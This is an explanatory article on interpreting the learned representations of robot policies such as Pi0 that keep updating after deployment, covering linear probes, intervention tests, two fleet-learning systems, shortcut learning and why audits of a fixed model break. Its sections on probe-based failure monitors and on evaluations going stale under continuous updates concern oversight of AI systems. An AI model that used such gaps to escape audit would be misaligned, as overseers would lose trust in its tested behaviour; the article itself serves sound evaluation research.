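# Interpreting the learned representations of robots that keep adapting after deployment

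## What a robot policy learns, and what it means to inspect it

A robot policy is a trained network that turns a robot's observations and instructions into actions. Interpretability research on these policies tries to determine what information the network encodes internally and how much of it affects the robot's actions. Researchers can't tell from a good test score alone why a robot succeeded. Most inspection methods assume that the network has finished learning. Researchers save its weights, study them, and treat the findings as true of the deployed robot. That assumption fails for robots that keep learning after deployment, because the saved network may be several updates older than the one controlling the robot.

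### One camera frame, from pixels to motors

A robot arm over a table with a bowl, a plate and a few other objects might be told to "put the bowl on the plate". One much-studied policy for such tasks is Pi0, from the company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *$\pi_0$*). It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model with an added part that produces actions.

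The robot's cameras deliver two or three pictures at a time. An image encoder turns patches of each picture into vectors, lists of numbers in the same format that the network uses for words. These vectors and those of the instruction then pass through the language backbone, an open vision-language model called PaliGemma with 3 billion parameters, whose layers mix information between them. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, takes in the arm's joint angles and produces the movement. It starts from random noise in the shape of an action chunk (a sequence of 50 future actions) and corrects the noise in ten steps:

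$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau+\delta} = \mathbf{A}^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(\mathbf{A}^{\tau}, \mathbf{o})$$

Here $\mathbf{A}$ is the chunk, $\mathbf{o}$ is the observation (pictures, instruction and joint angles), $v_\theta$ is the correction the network computes with its weights $\theta$, and $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 in steps of $\delta = 0.1$. After the last step, a conventional controller turns the actions into motor torques. The arm need not execute all 50 actions in a chunk. In the simulations in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026), Pi0 computes a new chunk after every five executed actions.

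Other VLAs differ in how they output actions. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has no separate action expert. It produces actions the way a language model produces words, using a small set of rarely used vocabulary entries to represent movements.

In Pi0 and its successor Pi0.5, information flows from the backbone to the action expert and never back, as *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) states for the newer model. Any information a researcher reads from the backbone is therefore available to the action expert, but which parts of it will shape the movement is not yet determined.

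A feedback loop that language models mostly lack also makes robot policies harder to inspect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's representation influences its action, the action changes the physical scene, and the changed scene produces the next representation. Two versions of a policy that start from the same frame will soon receive different camera frames, so a fair comparison has to run both on the same recorded frames.

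### Activations, neurons and directions

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input, and the pattern they form is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Each layer outputs one vector per image patch or word. Researchers often average these into a single vector per frame, which is convenient but loses what each patch contributed. Activations change with every frame while the weights stay fixed, but after a weight update, even an identical frame gives different activations.

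Inspection would be easy if one neuron (one entry in the vector) stood for the bowl and another for the plate. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) checked something close to this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer of Pi0 and of PaliGemma, listed the vocabulary words that each one pushes the output towards, and counted a neuron as meaningful if at least 4 of its top 30 words shared a pattern. Such patterns were about as common in Pi0 as in PaliGemma, so robot training had not removed them.

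Many neurons do have a readable theme, then, but 4 in 30 is a low bar. One PaliGemma neuron that they labelled "image-sourcing websites" promotes the names of four stock-photo sites and, in the same top ten, "uefa", "plak" and "makro". The usual explanation for such mixtures is a matter of counting. A network has more properties of the world to encode than it has neurons in a layer, so training spreads each property over many neurons and gives each neuron a share in many properties. On this view a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, a particular weighted mix of neurons. The idea comes from work on language models, and the evidence for robots is younger and thinner. (Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, are one way to search for such mixes.)

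Häon and colleagues also warn that the meaning of the vectors they studied can shift across models, tasks and time. A vector aligned with "up" in one setting may behave differently in another. This warning is directly relevant to robots that keep learning.

### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is the simplest instrument for reading such a direction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the idea, and Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, write it for a VLA as

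$$\phi(z) = w^{\top} z + b$$

where $z$ is the activation vector at some layer, $w$ holds one coefficient per neuron, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer encodes the bowl's position. She runs recorded frames through the policy, stores the activations, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that $\phi(z)$ comes as close as possible to the true position. The policy's own weights stay frozen throughout.

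The usual score for such a fit is R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_j$ is the true value in frame $j$, $\hat{y}_j$ is the probe's estimate and $\bar{y}$ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. Despite its name, $R^2$ can be negative on frames not used for fitting, because the probe's estimates there can be less accurate than the average. For example, if the bowl is at 10, 20 and 30 cm along the table in three frames and the probe estimates 30, 40 and 50 cm, the squared errors add up to 1,200 and the squared deviations from the average add up to 200, so $R^2 = 1 - 6 = -5$.

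That probe tracked the bowl perfectly, except for a constant 20 cm offset. So a strongly negative score can mean that the information is gone, or that it is still there in a form the old probe no longer fits. Fitting a new probe on the new activations helps to tell these apart, which becomes important once the network changes between fitting and testing.

How much a probe's good score shows about the network depends on how the data are split and what the probe predicts. Ruiz and colleagues keep whole episodes together when they divide data into fitting and testing sets, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and splitting them between the sets would inflate the probe's score. They treat the gripper's position as the easy target because Pi0 receives the arm's state as an input. The position of the object that the arm must move is a harder test, since the network has to infer it from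 the images.

A high probe score shows that the information is present and that a linear formula can extract it. This is enough for some purposes, such as detecting failures, because a monitor can work whether or not the policy itself uses the information. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted probes on Pi0.5 to estimate how much of a task remained, using only successful runs. Their monitor raised an alarm when a live run fell behind the normal schedule. Its AUROC (the chance that a failure gets a higher alarm score than a success, where guessing gives 0.5) was 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones.

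An audit, an inspection that supports a claim about how a system will behave, needs more than evidence that a probe can decode information from the system's activations. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another visible, reachable object. Linear probes could recover the newly named object from the policies' activations, but on real arms, Pi0.5 went for that object in only 10.8% of trials and for the original one in 80.8%. Someone relying on the probe alone would have predicted the wrong behaviour in most trials.

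To show that a policy uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the policy's activations and see whether its behavior changes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) removes the probe's direction from the activations and checks the effect on the actions. If there is no effect, the policy probably did not depend on that direction, although it may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere. Häon and colleagues instead forced chosen groups of neurons to high values while a robot arm worked. Their "low" group produced the lowest trajectories and their "slow" group the slowest movements, while the "high" and "fast" groups produced results much like those without intervention. This is causal evidence for some concepts in two pick-and-place tasks, but it is far from a full account of what the policy computes.

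### How a deployed robot can change

People use "a robot that keeps learning" to describe several arrangements, which leave different things to inspect. In an on-robot update, the robot trains on its own recent experience and overwrites some of its weights, so two robots of the same model can end up with different weights. In a fleet update, the operator pools recordings from many robots, trains centrally and sends one new set of weights to all of them. Inspectors then have a single new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to examine, and an error in it reaches every robot.

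A robot can also change while its weights stay frozen. It may keep a growing memory of past episodes, maps or corrections and feed relevant entries back into its input. It may also adapt within one episode, using recent observations or an internal state that disappears on reset. For instance, it may adjust its grip after the bowl turns out heavier than expected. Comparing weight files would reveal an on-robot or fleet update, but not a changed memory or a temporary adjustment that ended with the episode, so an inspector also has to ask what the operator saved besides the weights.

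Most controlled experiments study weight updates made in a fixed sequence. Continual learning means training on new tasks or data one after another without starting from scratch, usually with limited access to the old data. It risks forgetting, a loss of performance on an earlier task after later training. A common remedy is experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into training on the new one. The standard setting in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Huihan Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores 1,000 samples per task, about a fifth of each task's data. Ruiz and colleagues store the same amount and draw half of every training batch from it.

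Researchers usually measure forgetting with negative backward transfer. Write $s_{k,i}$ for the success rate on task $i$ after training up to task $k$, out of $K$ tasks. Then

$$\mathrm{NBT}_i = \frac{1}{K-i}\sum_{k=i+1}^{K}\left(s_{i,i} - s_{k,i}\right)$$

and the overall score is the average over tasks. If the arm manages the bowl task 80% of the time right after learning it, then 60% and 40% after two further tasks, the score for that task is 0.3. Zero means no forgetting on average, and a negative score means that later training helped. The measure has a blind spot, which Huihan Liu and colleagues note: a policy that was poor at a task from the start has little to lose and can score as well as one that stays excellent. It also depends on the conditions of the test.

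### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

Those conditions are in-distribution when they resemble the training data and out-of-distribution when they differ from it. For example, a task with a bowl on the usual table under the usual camera is in-distribution, but the same task may become out-of-distribution if the camera moves. Much of the robot evidence below comes from two simulated benchmarks that can test this distinction.

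Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built the original *LIBERO* benchmark to study lifelong learning, also called continual learning. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm remotely. The simulator counts a run as a success when stated conditions hold, such as the bowl being on the plate. Experiments mostly use four suites of ten tasks each.

| Suite | What varies between tasks | Example instruction |
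|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the bowl starts | Pick up the black bowl next to the ramekin and place it on the plate |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object to move | Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket |
| LIBERO-Goal | What to do, with which object, and where it should end up | Put the bowl on the plate |
| LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long | All of these and the surroundings, in longer tasks | Turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it |

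The remaining 90 tasks, LIBERO-90, are for pretraining. All tasks in LIBERO-Goal use the same objects in the same arrangement, so the first image cannot indicate which task the robot should do.

LIBERO-Plus, by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, keeps these tasks and disturbs the conditions. Its 10,030 variants cover seven kinds of change:

- object layout, with extra objects on the table or the target in a new pose
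- camera viewpoint, for example up to twice the original distance
- the arm's starting pose
- the wording of the instruction
- lighting
- background textures
- sensor noise, such as blur

In the 2025 results, Pi0's success rate fell from 94.2% on the original tasks to 15.8% with a changed camera and 6.6% with a changed starting pose, but only to 79.6% with changed lighting. Newer policies do much better. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% for camera changes, 66.0% for starting pose and 98.3% for lighting. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another new model scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training, so a gap remains even when the standard score is near 100%.

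Whether a condition is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changed starting poses. When a robot learns on the job, each batch of new data changes which conditions are out-of-distribution, and that set can grow or shrink.

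Anyone who has to vouch for such a robot faces three questions. The first is what makes inspection harder when the policy keeps changing. The second is how shortcuts get into the representations, and whether further training can add more. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but doesn't determine it in the world. The third is which tools could track a representation from one checkpoint to the next closely enough to show when an earlier finding is no longer true.

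## Robot fleets that learn while they work

A robot policy is harder to inspect when it keeps changing as the robot works. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), by Wang, Li and colleagues, describes such a policy, shared by a fleet of 16 two-armed AgiBot robots. Four of the fleet's eight tasks were grocery jobs, such as restocking a freezer or returning a misplaced item to its shelf. The other four (brewing Gongfu tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes) typically took three to five minutes per attempt. The fleet builds on *SOP* (2026), by Pan, Feng and colleagues, a system that sends data from robots to a central computer and sends new weights back.

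### One turn of the loop

The loop starts from Pi0.5. The team first trained it to imitate 336.6 hours of human demonstrations and kept a frozen copy. They then trained it further on a 652.5-hour dataset that added good and bad runs by earlier policies, and recordings of people deliberately exploring ways to fail. The robots started work only after this offline stage.

Each robot does its task alone until a person watching steps in. The record includes the person's corrective movements as well as the robot's own. At the end of each episode (one attempt at a task), the attempt gets a score of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the robot uploads the episode to a buffer that the whole fleet shares. The central learner draws about half of each training batch from this buffer and half from the old store. It publishes new policy weights every 50 training steps.

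Robots load new weights between episodes because, as Pan and colleagues explain, switching partway through an episode would corrupt the logged data. In an eight-hour run, finished episodes became available for training after a median of 41 seconds, and robots had loaded newly published weights after a median of 38 seconds.

### How the fleet decides what to reinforce

A single success label at the end of a tea run gives no hint as to which of several thousand movements deserve the credit. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate from an observation $\mathbf{o}$ and an action chunk $\mathbf{A}$ how likely the run is to end well. Its objective is

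$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{A}) - y\big)^2\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma^{H}\,\mathrm{Quant}_{\kappa}\big(V(\mathbf{o}')\big)$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the run succeeds during this chunk and 0 otherwise, $\mathbf{o}'$ is the observation after the chunk, and $\gamma^{H}$ is a discount close to 1 (about 0.997 for a chunk of 30 actions). The last chunk of a successful run has a target of 1. The target for the chunk before it is based on the estimate at the start of the last chunk, so credit propagates backwards through the run.

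The term $V$ gives the method its name, Distributional Implicit Value Learning. $V(\mathbf{o})$ is a whole distribution, the spread of critic estimates over the actions that the records contain for that situation. The team fits it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\big(Q(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{A}) \mid \mathbf{o}\big)\right]$$

and then reads off a quantile at level $\kappa$. Suppose that from some position of the teapot, eight of ten recorded chunks have an estimate of 0.2 and two have 0.9. The average is 0.34, which makes the position look poor even though a good continuation exists. The quantile at level 0.9 is 0.9. When the distribution is spread out, $\kappa$ drops, so the target becomes more cautious where the evidence is mixed. And because the quantile comes from recorded actions, the target doesn't depend on guesses about movements that no robot has tried.

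A second algorithm, Q-learning with Adjoint Matching, turns these estimates into a new policy. It aims for

$$\pi^{*}(\mathbf{A}\mid\mathbf{o}) \propto \pi_{\beta}(\mathbf{A}\mid\mathbf{o})\,\exp\!\big(Q(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{A})/\lambda\big)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the frozen imitation policy and $\lambda = 2$ sets how much the critic counts. If two chunks are equally likely under $\pi_\beta$ and the critic's estimates for them are 0.9 and 0.2, the target makes the better one $e^{0.35} \approx 1.4$ times as likely as the other. Movements that the imitation policy would almost never produce stay rare.

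The direct way to train towards this target would be to trace the critic's gradient back through every denoising step that produces a chunk. That is expensive and unstable, so Adjoint Matching gives the network a local target at each step instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1 \left\| \frac{2\,(v_\theta - v_\beta)}{\sigma_\tau} + \sigma_\tau\, g_\tau \right\|^2 d\tau\right]$$

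Here $v_\theta$ is the policy's correction, as in the formula for Pi0, $v_\beta$ is the frozen policy's correction, and $\sigma_\tau$ is a fixed weight. At the finished chunk, the vector $g_\tau$ points in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate, and the algorithm carries it back along the frozen policy's path. The loss is zero when $v_\theta = v_\beta - \sigma_\tau^2 g_\tau/2$, which is the frozen policy's correction plus a nudge towards higher estimates.

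### What the 95% means

Each method that learned online had four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of new experience.

| Method | How it learns | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Copies demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RECAP | Two rounds of collecting runs, then retraining on the better actions | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger | Imitation during work, with people taking over when needed | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
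| Learning while Deploying, offline stage | The two algorithms above, on stored data | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning while Deploying, online | The same, plus the fleet's new experience | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The average of 0.95 combines two measures. A grocery attempt either succeeds or fails. On the long tasks, human evaluators give each sub-step 1, 0.5 or 0, so a score of 0.90 for fruit juice doesn't mean nine juices in ten were finished without a fault. The results table has no trial counts, which makes the small differences among the grocery scores hard to interpret. The rise from 0.79 to 0.91 on the long tasks is the best evidence that learning during deployment helped, since the offline policy had already used all the stored data.

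Wang and colleagues plotted the critic's estimates over time, which rose during a successful tea run and stayed lower in a failed one, but they did not examine what the policy encodes. The critic is a separate network that stays on the central computer. Its curves help explain what training rewards, but they do not show the representations of the policy, which moves the arms.

### Ninety-six robots and no corrections

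Five months later, in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) had robots keep learning without human corrections. They started with five versions of Pi0, one for each task, which had already learned from demonstrations and from people taking over. After that, operators only reset the scene, monitored safety, and labelled each episode as a success or a failure.

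Successful episodes from all robots go into a shared buffer, and the policy learns to imitate the actions in them. Failed episodes are never examples to copy. They serve as search queries:

1. The system takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end of the failed attempt.
2. It encodes each frame with an image encoder and adds the joint angles.
3. It searches the buffer for the ten successful runs that contain the best-matching stretch, allowing for differences in speed.
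4. It extends each stretch by a second on either side and raises the chance that training will draw on it.

For example, if one robot topples the lid of a phone box, the policy trains more on other robots' successful lid placements. The objective is ordinary imitation with weights,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,\log \pi_\theta(\mathbf{A}_i \mid \mathbf{o}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the priority of the successful chunk $\mathbf{A}_i$. Each new search multiplies the old priorities by 0.88 before adding to them, so the influence of old failures fades. (Log-probabilities are awkward to compute for Pi0, so the team uses its usual denoising loss as a substitute.)

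The team tested every final policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. The scores below are success rates in percent.

| Task | Robots in training | Starting policy | RLT | RECAP | Fleet experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 99.2 |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 98.3 |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0 | 75.8 | 82.5 | 97.5 |
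| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 93.3 |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 98.3 |

Only phone packaging used all 96 robots. The evaluation is more careful than that of the 16-robot fleet, but the methods it compares had very different amounts of data. RLT learns a small correction on top of the frozen policy from a single robot, and for phone packaging it had about 40 episodes. RECAP had 1,436, while a run with 96 robots collected 9,834. The table supports the claim that much more experience helped, but provides little evidence about which algorithm would perform best with equal data.

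Two of the team's other results are more worrying for anyone who approves updates. With only four robots, training lowered the success rate on phone packaging from 79.2% to 50.8%. With 16 robots but no failure-guided search, the rate ended at 64.2%. So this kind of training loop can make a policy much worse than the one it started from, even though it imitates only actions from successful runs.

The robots also finish episodes at different times. The median episode lasted 3.2 minutes, but resets and faults delayed some robots, and individual robots completed between 45 and 222 episodes in the day. Yu and colleagues replayed the logged times and found that the fleet would have collected only 33% as many episodes if each update had waited for every robot to finish one. They therefore let robots, cloud servers and training run independently, with new weights going out every 500 training steps.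 The cloud servers compute actions for whichever robots are waiting, so two robots may act on different versions of the policy at the same time. Each reply carries a tag for the version that produced it.

This team didn't examine the policy's internals either. Their figures show which successful clips were retrieved for a failure, which is a check on the choice of training data.

### What an audit of a fixed model assumes

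Suppose an auditor receives the phone-packaging policy in the morning. She saves the weights, looks through the training data for misleading cues, records some typical frames, fits probes, runs trials and writes a report. Each step depends on something the learning loop changes.

Her report assumes that one version is in use, but redeployment breaks that assumption. A seven-to-eight-hour run of the 96-robot system would produce about 20 versions if it used its full schedule of 10,000 training steps, and several might be active at once. A finding about "the policy" therefore has to name a version, and anyone applying it to an accident has to know which version was controlling the arm. The version tags make this possible if the operator keeps them with the weights.

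The search through the training data assumes that the data are known and complete, but the shared buffer keeps growing. In the 16-robot fleet, new recordings make up about half of every batch. That fleet's learner works from numbered snapshots of its data, so an auditor could in principle recover the data behind an update. In the 96-robot system, the auditor would also need the priorities, because two policies can train on the same buffer but weight its contents very differently. The labels don't help the auditor find bad cues, because they record only whether the phone ended up in the box. An episode that succeeded through a shortcut therefore counts as a good example, and the next section covers how this can entrench the shortcut.

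Her sample of typical frames assumes a stable input distribution, but a robot's actions affect what its camera sees, so the distribution shifts when the policy changes. Phone packaging has ten steps, and a policy that usually fails at the third will rarely produce a frame of the lid going on. After a successful update such frames become common, but the morning's sample contains few of them. Conditions also vary from robot to robot. In the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their episodes while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs, although all four used the same policy.

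The probes assume that the weights are the same as when she fitted them. Each policy update breaks this assumption for the layers it changes, but not necessarily for the others. During online learning, Wang and colleagues freeze the vision-language backbone and update only the action expert, to save computation and preserve the pretrained representations. Since the action expert sends nothing back to the backbone, an identical frame produces the same backbone activations after an update, and a probe fitted there gives the same readings. But the action expert may use this information differently. For example, it may start to depend on the position of a cup that had no effect on its movements before. The probe's score would stay the same while the result of an earlier intervention test became outdated, so in this fleet causal evidence goes out of date sooner than probe results.

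Yu and colleagues' search compares new failures with stored successes, which only works if the same encoder has processed both. They therefore froze a copy of the policy's image encoder at the start of fleet learning and used it for every search. This keeps the measurements comparable, but researchers can't use the copy to see how the working policy's own encoding has changed.

Finally, her trials depend on having time to test before release. Neither team describes a test that new weights must pass before the robots use them. Under the 96-robot team's own protocol, testing one packaging policy takes 60 attempts on each of two robots, at two to three minutes per attempt, which adds up to two to three hours, not counting resets. On the full schedule, new weights would go out roughly every 20 to 25 minutes.

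### The fixed-object argument and the case for batches

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that an evaluator's report is informative about a deployed AI model only because that model is the same one the evaluator tested. If the weights change during use, people are soon using a version that nobody has tested. The essay extends the point to interpretability, whose methods for finding features and circuits mostly describe a static system. There are no mature tools yet for checking whether a mechanism survived the last million updates.

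The essay is about language models and uses a hypothetical coding assistant as its example, so it does not measure how quickly an evaluation becomes outdated. The two fleets provide some of this evidence, since both updated their weights while working and one design could lose almost 30 percentage points in a single training run. However, neither fleet learned online for longer than about a working day, and operators supervised the robots throughout. The drift of such a policy over months with ordinary customers has not been measured.

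The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that continuous tests may become training data. This has already happened with robots. The offline store of Wang and colleagues includes 128 hours of runs from evaluations of earlier policies. Learning from those runs is legitimate because they were real attempts at the tasks, but a later test under the same conditions is no longer independent evidence of how the policy copes with new conditions. A simple way to avoid this is to keep test robots' data out of the buffer, as the 96-robot study did with two robots.

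More basically, operators don't have to let the weights change continuously. They can collect experience with a frozen policy, train a candidate on it separately, freeze and test the candidate, and only then send it to every robot. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that, with the discrete updates companies make to language models today, an evaluation holds until the next update, when evaluators test again. Updating robots this way gives researchers a fixed model to study for each release.

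Both fleets instead used continuous updates without a gate, one every 50 training steps and the other every 500. Their headline scores, however, come from the conventional procedure of testing a policy after its training is over. The 98.3% score for phone packaging is for a checkpoint that the team took after learning had converged, so it doesn't guarantee that the versions that packed phones earlier that day performed as well.

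The objection to gates is that robots learn best when corrections reach the policy quickly. Pan and colleagues report that their streaming system often at least doubled the success rates that the same learning algorithms reached without it. But the system changes several things together, including how data from different robots are combined, so the gain can't be attributed to speed alone. Yu and colleagues ran a narrower test on phone packaging with 16 robots, varying only the interval between updates. Updating every 500 steps gave 104 successes in 120 trials, compared with 96 for every 1,500 steps and 90 for every 100 steps. Faster updates were therefore not always better, and tripling the interval from 500 steps reduced the number of successes modestly, a difference that could partly be chance.

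How long a gate takes also depends on how many robots do the testing. With 20 robots testing instead of two, the 120 trials would take about a quarter of an hour, plus resets. For a fleet of 96, that is a real loss of working time but hardly a prohibitive one, and an operator who releases weekly would barely notice it.

With a gate of this sort, the auditor again has a single version, a closed set of training data and time to test, provided that every robot switches to the new release. The input distribution still isn't stable, because the new policy will lead to situations that the old one rarely reached. She also has to check her probes and repeat her intervention tests for each release. How long the resulting evidence should count, and who must renew it, is partly a legal question, which a later section covers.

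## Generalist policies that learn the scene instead of the task

A generalist policy is a single network that learns many tasks, usually from data that many laboratories collected on different robots. The instruction is supposed to determine which task it does. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three such policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently reached for a Coke can. The training data included both tasks, but in separate sub-datasets that looked different. The policies had apparently learned to infer the task from the scene.

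### A cue in place of a cause

An observation contains factors $u$ that determine the right action, such as the instruction and the position of the bowl. It also contains factors $v$ that don't, such as the tablecloth or the camera angle. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write the condition for a sound policy as

$$P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$$

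where $a$ is the action. If the bowl and the instruction stay the same, a new tablecloth must not change the movement. A policy that violates this condition has learned a shortcut. Training data make one possible when $u$ and $v$ are statistically dependent, for instance because every demonstration of the bowl task used the same tablecloth.

The condition restricts only what affects the action, so the network can still encode other information. For example, a policy may well need to represent the camera angle to work out where the bowl is.

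Researchers in imitation learning knew about this problem before VLAs, and De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named it causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a network learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking, the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives on its own, the light stays off until the network brakes, so nothing prompts it to brake.

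Tong and colleagues suggest that a network might prefer $v$, even when $u$ predicts the action better, because $v$ may be easier to extract from the input. In a simple invented example, the right action is $a = +1$ or $-1$. The cause is $u = a$, which is always right. The cue $v$ is three times as large, $+3$ or $-3$, and its sign agrees with $a$ in 90% of frames. A linear policy $f = w_u u + w_v v$ starts with both weights at zero and learns by gradient descent on the squared error.

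At the first step, each weight grows in proportion to the average product of its input and the action, which is 1 for $u$ and $3 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 2.4$ for $v$. The cue then contributes $2.4 \times 3 = 7.2$ to the output for every 1 that the cause contributes, so the policy is wrong on every frame where they disagree. Long training would correct this, because those frames keep producing errors. But if cue and cause agree in every training frame, the weights settle at $w_u = 0.1$ and $w_v = 0.3$. These weights fit the training data perfectly, so more training on the same data would not change them, even though they give $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$ when the cue points the wrong way.

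Real policies can be similarly sensitive to irrelevant input, even though they are not linear. OpenVLA's action-prediction performance fell by 36% when Wu, Luo and colleagues moved a patch of light in the background (*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, 2025).

### How a collection of datasets reveals the task

Xing and colleagues looked for the source of such correlations in Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot episodes. They analysed a selection of 27 sub-datasets that several well-known policies used for pretraining. They encoded the first image of each episode with two pretrained image encoders, scaled the resulting vectors to the same length, and measured the diversity of a sub-dataset $D_i$ as

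$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,x' \sim D_i}\left[e^{-t\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}\right]}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the vectors for two random episodes, and $t$ sets how similar two images must be to count as near-duplicates. The score has a minimum of 1, which occurs when all the images are identical. A corresponding disparity score compares images from different sub-datasets.

The robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than common image collections. Even DROID, a newer dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than those collections. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with hardly any overlap, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation. But their instructions were fairly similar, because much of robotics consists of picking, placing, opening and closing. The scenes therefore differ much more between sub-datasets than the instructions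 do, as with the large cue and the small cause in the example above.

To show why this matters, Xing and colleagues calculate the normalised mutual information between $u$ and $v$. It is 0 if the scene carries no information about the task and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks and no scenes in common, it is

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}, \qquad C = H(u_1) + H(u_2) + H(v_1) + H(v_2)$$

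where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of variety in bits, within each sub-dataset. With one task and one camera angle in each, $C = 0$ and the score is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, every entropy is 2 bits, $C = 8$, and the score falls to 1/3.

Despite that fall, the camera angle in both cases still reveals exactly which sub-dataset a frame came from, which is one bit of information about the task. Variety within the sub-datasets makes this bit a smaller part of the information the policy needs, but doesn't remove it. Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove it, and Xing and colleagues' upper bound for that case drops to zero when the two share all their tasks and scenes equally.

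The calculation assumes that tasks and scenes are independent within each sub-dataset, which Xing and colleagues acknowledge is untrue of some real ones. They therefore tested the idea with two artificial sub-datasets from LIBERO-Spatial, each with its own range of camera angles and its own set of object positions. They trained a small vision-only policy and a small VLA from scratch, fine-tuned Pi0, and tested all three on camera angles from one sub-dataset combined with object positions from the other. In the most fragmented settings, all three policies relied on the camera angle and never succeeded on these new combinations. More variety within each sub-dataset, or less distance between the two, generally reduced this reliance. However, more object positions did not help the vision-only policy, perhaps because it had no instruction to help it identify what mattered.

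More variety can also make generalization worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, the small VLA's success on crossed pairs of task and angle fell to zero, because each angle had come to identify a single task.

They repeated the experiment on a real arm with two cameras and two objects. Fine-tuned Pi0 succeeded in 20% of crossed trials, with a human-assessed shortcut score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0, even though the new data showed neither original object from its missing angle. Generating the missing views with an image model instead gave 55% success and a shortcut score of 0.15.

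These experiments show that fragmented data can cause shortcuts, even in a pretrained policy. They don't identify which shortcuts the policies trained on Open X-Embodiment use, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge. A robot fleet can fragment its own data in the same way. If each robot has a fixed station, a fixed camera and its own usual jobs, it contributes a narrow sub-dataset to the shared buffer, and adding robots adds fragments unless some jobs rotate between stations.

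### Instructions that a probe can read and the arm does not follow

Shortcuts are harder to find because the neglected information can remain in the network. Jiang and colleagues' target swaps, described earlier, showed that a policy can encode the name of a new object while the arm reaches for the old one. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a mechanistic study from March 2026, found a similar gap between encoding and behavior across five VLAs. Linear probes on late layers identified the category of prompt, such as a correct, empty or negated instruction, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when instructed not to do a task, Pi0.5 completed it in 29 of 30 runs.

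The 99% figure measures only recognition of the prompt type. It is not evidence of grounding, which means linking the words to the right object in the picture and is much harder than recognising the prompt type.

The policies' reliance on the instruction varied with the task and the model. With an empty prompt, Pi0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of LIBERO-Object runs but only 5.8% of runs on LIBERO-Goal, where every task starts from the same scene. Also with an empty prompt, a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA succeeded in 96% of LIBERO-Object runs, while SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, failed all 500.

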